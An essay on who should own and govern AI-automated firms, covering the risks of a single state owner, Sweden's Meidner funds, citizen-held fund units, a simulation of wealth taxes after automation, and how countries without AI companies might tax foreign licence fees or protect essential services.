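### When the owner also pays, regulates and polices

Leon Trotsky helped found a state that owned nearly everything. After he lost power, he wrote that in a country where the state is the only employer, opposition means "death by slow starvation". A state that owned all the machines would be more dangerous in one respect, because it would not need its opponents' work.

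Suppose the council owned all the town's firms. A resident who quarrelled with it would depend on the same few people for her income, food and flat, and they would also write the rules and command the police robots. While the ten owned the firms, they and the council could obstruct each other, and a resident in trouble with one might get help from the other. Residents can vote the council out, which they could never do to the ten owners. But the council's members could manipulate an election more easily if they also controlled every voter's livelihood.

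Common ownership would also give citizens a reason to oppose rules that protect them. If a new safety rule cut the value of American AI companies by 10 per cent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and a 5 per cent payout would fall by about $100 a person. Voters might still support the rule despite that loss. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that a government presence in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate rival companies, but this would be hard to enforce because the commission's directors would sit on every board.

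Socialists have long proposed to avoid the danger of a single owner by dividing power among thousands of workplaces. Under both Rawls's liberal socialism and the proposal in *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work*, the workers in each firm share in running it. Full automation removes those workers, so a country that wanted common ownership would have to divide power some other way.

Sweden's experience shows how difficult this can be. In the mid-1970s the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits to union-controlled funds every year. A company that earned 10 per cent on its capital would have issued shares worth about 2 per cent of that capital a year, and the funds would have owned half the company after roughly 35 years. Business owners campaigned fiercely against the plan. Parliament passed a much weaker version,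 which set up five regional funds in 1984, and a new government dissolved them in the early 1990s and put much of the money into research foundations. No Swede had an individual account in the funds, so nobody could complain of losing one. When Britain closed its Child Trust Fund, children kept the money already in their names.

A public fund would therefore be safer if every citizen owned a unit of it in their own name and could not sell it. Courts could then protect the units as property, while the fund still voted all its shares together.

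Several funds would be safer than one. In 2001 Sweden divided most of its public pension reserves among four funds with the same task, partly so that no single state investor would dominate its stock market. It has since merged some funds to save money. The town could set up five and let residents choose which of them casts their votes, with the right to switch every year. An official who gained control of one fund would command only the votes of the residents who had chosen it, and would probably lose many of them to the other four. This works only if different people appoint each fund's trustees, because a council that chose all five boards would in effect control all five funds.

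Trustees who answered to nobody would be a new set of masters, even if they were independent of the council. Residents could keep the largest decisions for themselves, such as whether to sell a firm or build weapons. A panel of residents chosen by lot could hear the arguments on matters too detailed for a general vote and dismiss trustees who ignored its verdict. Most people would still have to trust others on most questions, but they would have several ways to withdraw that trust.

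Payments are easier to protect than votes. Congress does not have to approve Americans' Social Security payments each year, because the law that created the benefit also provides the money. Congress could do the same with an AI fund by making an equal share for every citizen automatic and letting politicians decide only how to use the rest.

Meade's silent shares would limit the council more than any of these remedies, because it would have no votes to misuse. But if the public held a silent half of every firm and the ten owners held the voting half, those ten people would still run the economy. Meade's plan works best when many people own the voting half, so it complements a property-owning democracy but cannot replace one. Alternatively, a fund could abstain on ordinary business and vote only to stop abuses, such as selling assets cheaply to insiders or refusing to serve a critic.

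### Countries that own no AI companies

All of this assumes that the companies are within the government's reach, but in Britain the largest ones mostly are not. New Statesman argues that Britain has too little AI industry of its own to even begin a debate like America's, and the Institute for the Future of Work's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) calls the British problem "different, and more hazardous".

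*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* explores the difference with a computer model of 2,000 people over 600 periods. Machines' share of tasks rises from half to about 95 per cent. Some people keep earning higher returns on their wealth than others, as real investors do, which concentrates ownership. With no government, the richest 1 per cent end up with about 24 per cent of the wealth. The study then compares taxes by their effect on the Gini measure of inequality, which runs from 0 to 1.

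| Policy | Inequality of wealth (Gini) |
| --- | --- |
| No government | 0.63 |
| Income tax and a basic income | 0.58 |
| Wealth tax of 1 per cent | 0.19 |
| Wealth tax of 2 per cent | 0.15 |
| Wealth tax of 5 per cent | 0.17 |
| Wealth tax with higher rates on larger fortunes | 0.17 |

Taxing wealth works far better than taxing income, and most of the effect comes from the first percentage point of tax. At a 5 per cent rate, people move about 7.6 per cent of their wealth abroad to avoid the tax, but counting that wealth barely changes the result.

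The study treats the size of the fall as an upper limit. In the model, owners pay part of the tax in shares, valued as in the company's books, and the model leaves out any drop in price from everyone having to give up shares at once. A republican should also worry that the shares go to the state, which gradually becomes the majority owner of the economy. The Gini figure covers only what individuals own, so 0.15 could describe a country whose citizens are very equal but all depend on the same government.

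In the model, what a country should tax depends on where the AI's owners live. Most live in the United States, so the profits stay there and wealth taxes can share them out. Britain pays foreign owners a licence fee for using their AI. The study sets the fee at a quarter of the value that cognitive work adds, or about an eighth of everything the country produces. The foreign owners use the fee to buy British capital and eventually own most of it. A British wealth tax cannot reach them because they don't live in Britain.

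Ordinary taxes on company profits also leave the fee untaxed. Suppose a second town has no AI companies of its own, and its firms earn $100 million a year before they pay for AI. If a foreign supplier charges them $25 million, they make $75 million, and a 40 per cent tax on profits raises $30 million. If the supplier raises its fee to $100 million, the firms make no profit and the tax raises nothing. A 30 per cent tax on that $100 million fee would still raise $30 million.

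The study therefore recommends that countries like Britain tax AI sales where the customers are, or tax the fee as it leaves the country. Persuading the supplier to build data centres in Britain would not capture the fee, since the owner could still collect it abroad. The forecast depends on AI companies charging much more than their costs, and the study notes that the leading ones were still making losses. If competition drove prices down, the tax would raise less and be less necessary.

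The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Tax treaties often cap such charges well below the 30 per cent that the study tests. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on the revenue of large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax just before the first payments were due. Even in a rich democracy with its own courts and parliament, a foreign president had a large say in whom the government could tax.

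### Whether foreign shares protect a country

A country that cannot tax foreign AI companies could buy part of them. If the second town's supplier makes $25 million a year and investors expect a 5 per cent return, the company is worth $500 million. The town could buy 40 per cent for $200 million and receive $10 million a year. Norway has done something similar on a huge scale, but it had oil to pay for it. Most countries would have to save the money out of wages and taxes while they still had them, and the shares might be very expensive by then.

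Owning shares in foreign companies protects a country's income better than its freedom. The government where a company is based can tax the dividends, cancel the votes or freeze the holding, and foreign shareholders cannot vote that government out. Under Sanders's bill, for example, which is not aimed at foreigners, a Norwegian fund that owned 1 per cent of an American AI company would own half of 1 per cent after the company issued its new shares. American shareholders would lose the same proportion, but as citizens they would have a claim on the public fund, and Norwegians would not. If enough countries held shares in one another's companies, each could retaliate, which might make all of them more careful. But a country with no companies worth seizing would have to rely on its allies.

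A share also doesn't entitle its owner to the company's services. If Washington ordered American suppliers to stop serving Britain, British investors might keep receiving dividends while British hospitals lost the software they ran on. A country would be better protected against that if it had suppliers in several rival countries and enough computers at home to run essential services. The computers would help only if they ran software that no foreign company could switch off. This domestic system might be slower and more expensive than the best foreign one, and in most years it would look like a waste of money. But a government that could fall back on it could refuse a foreign demand without putting its own hospitals at risk.
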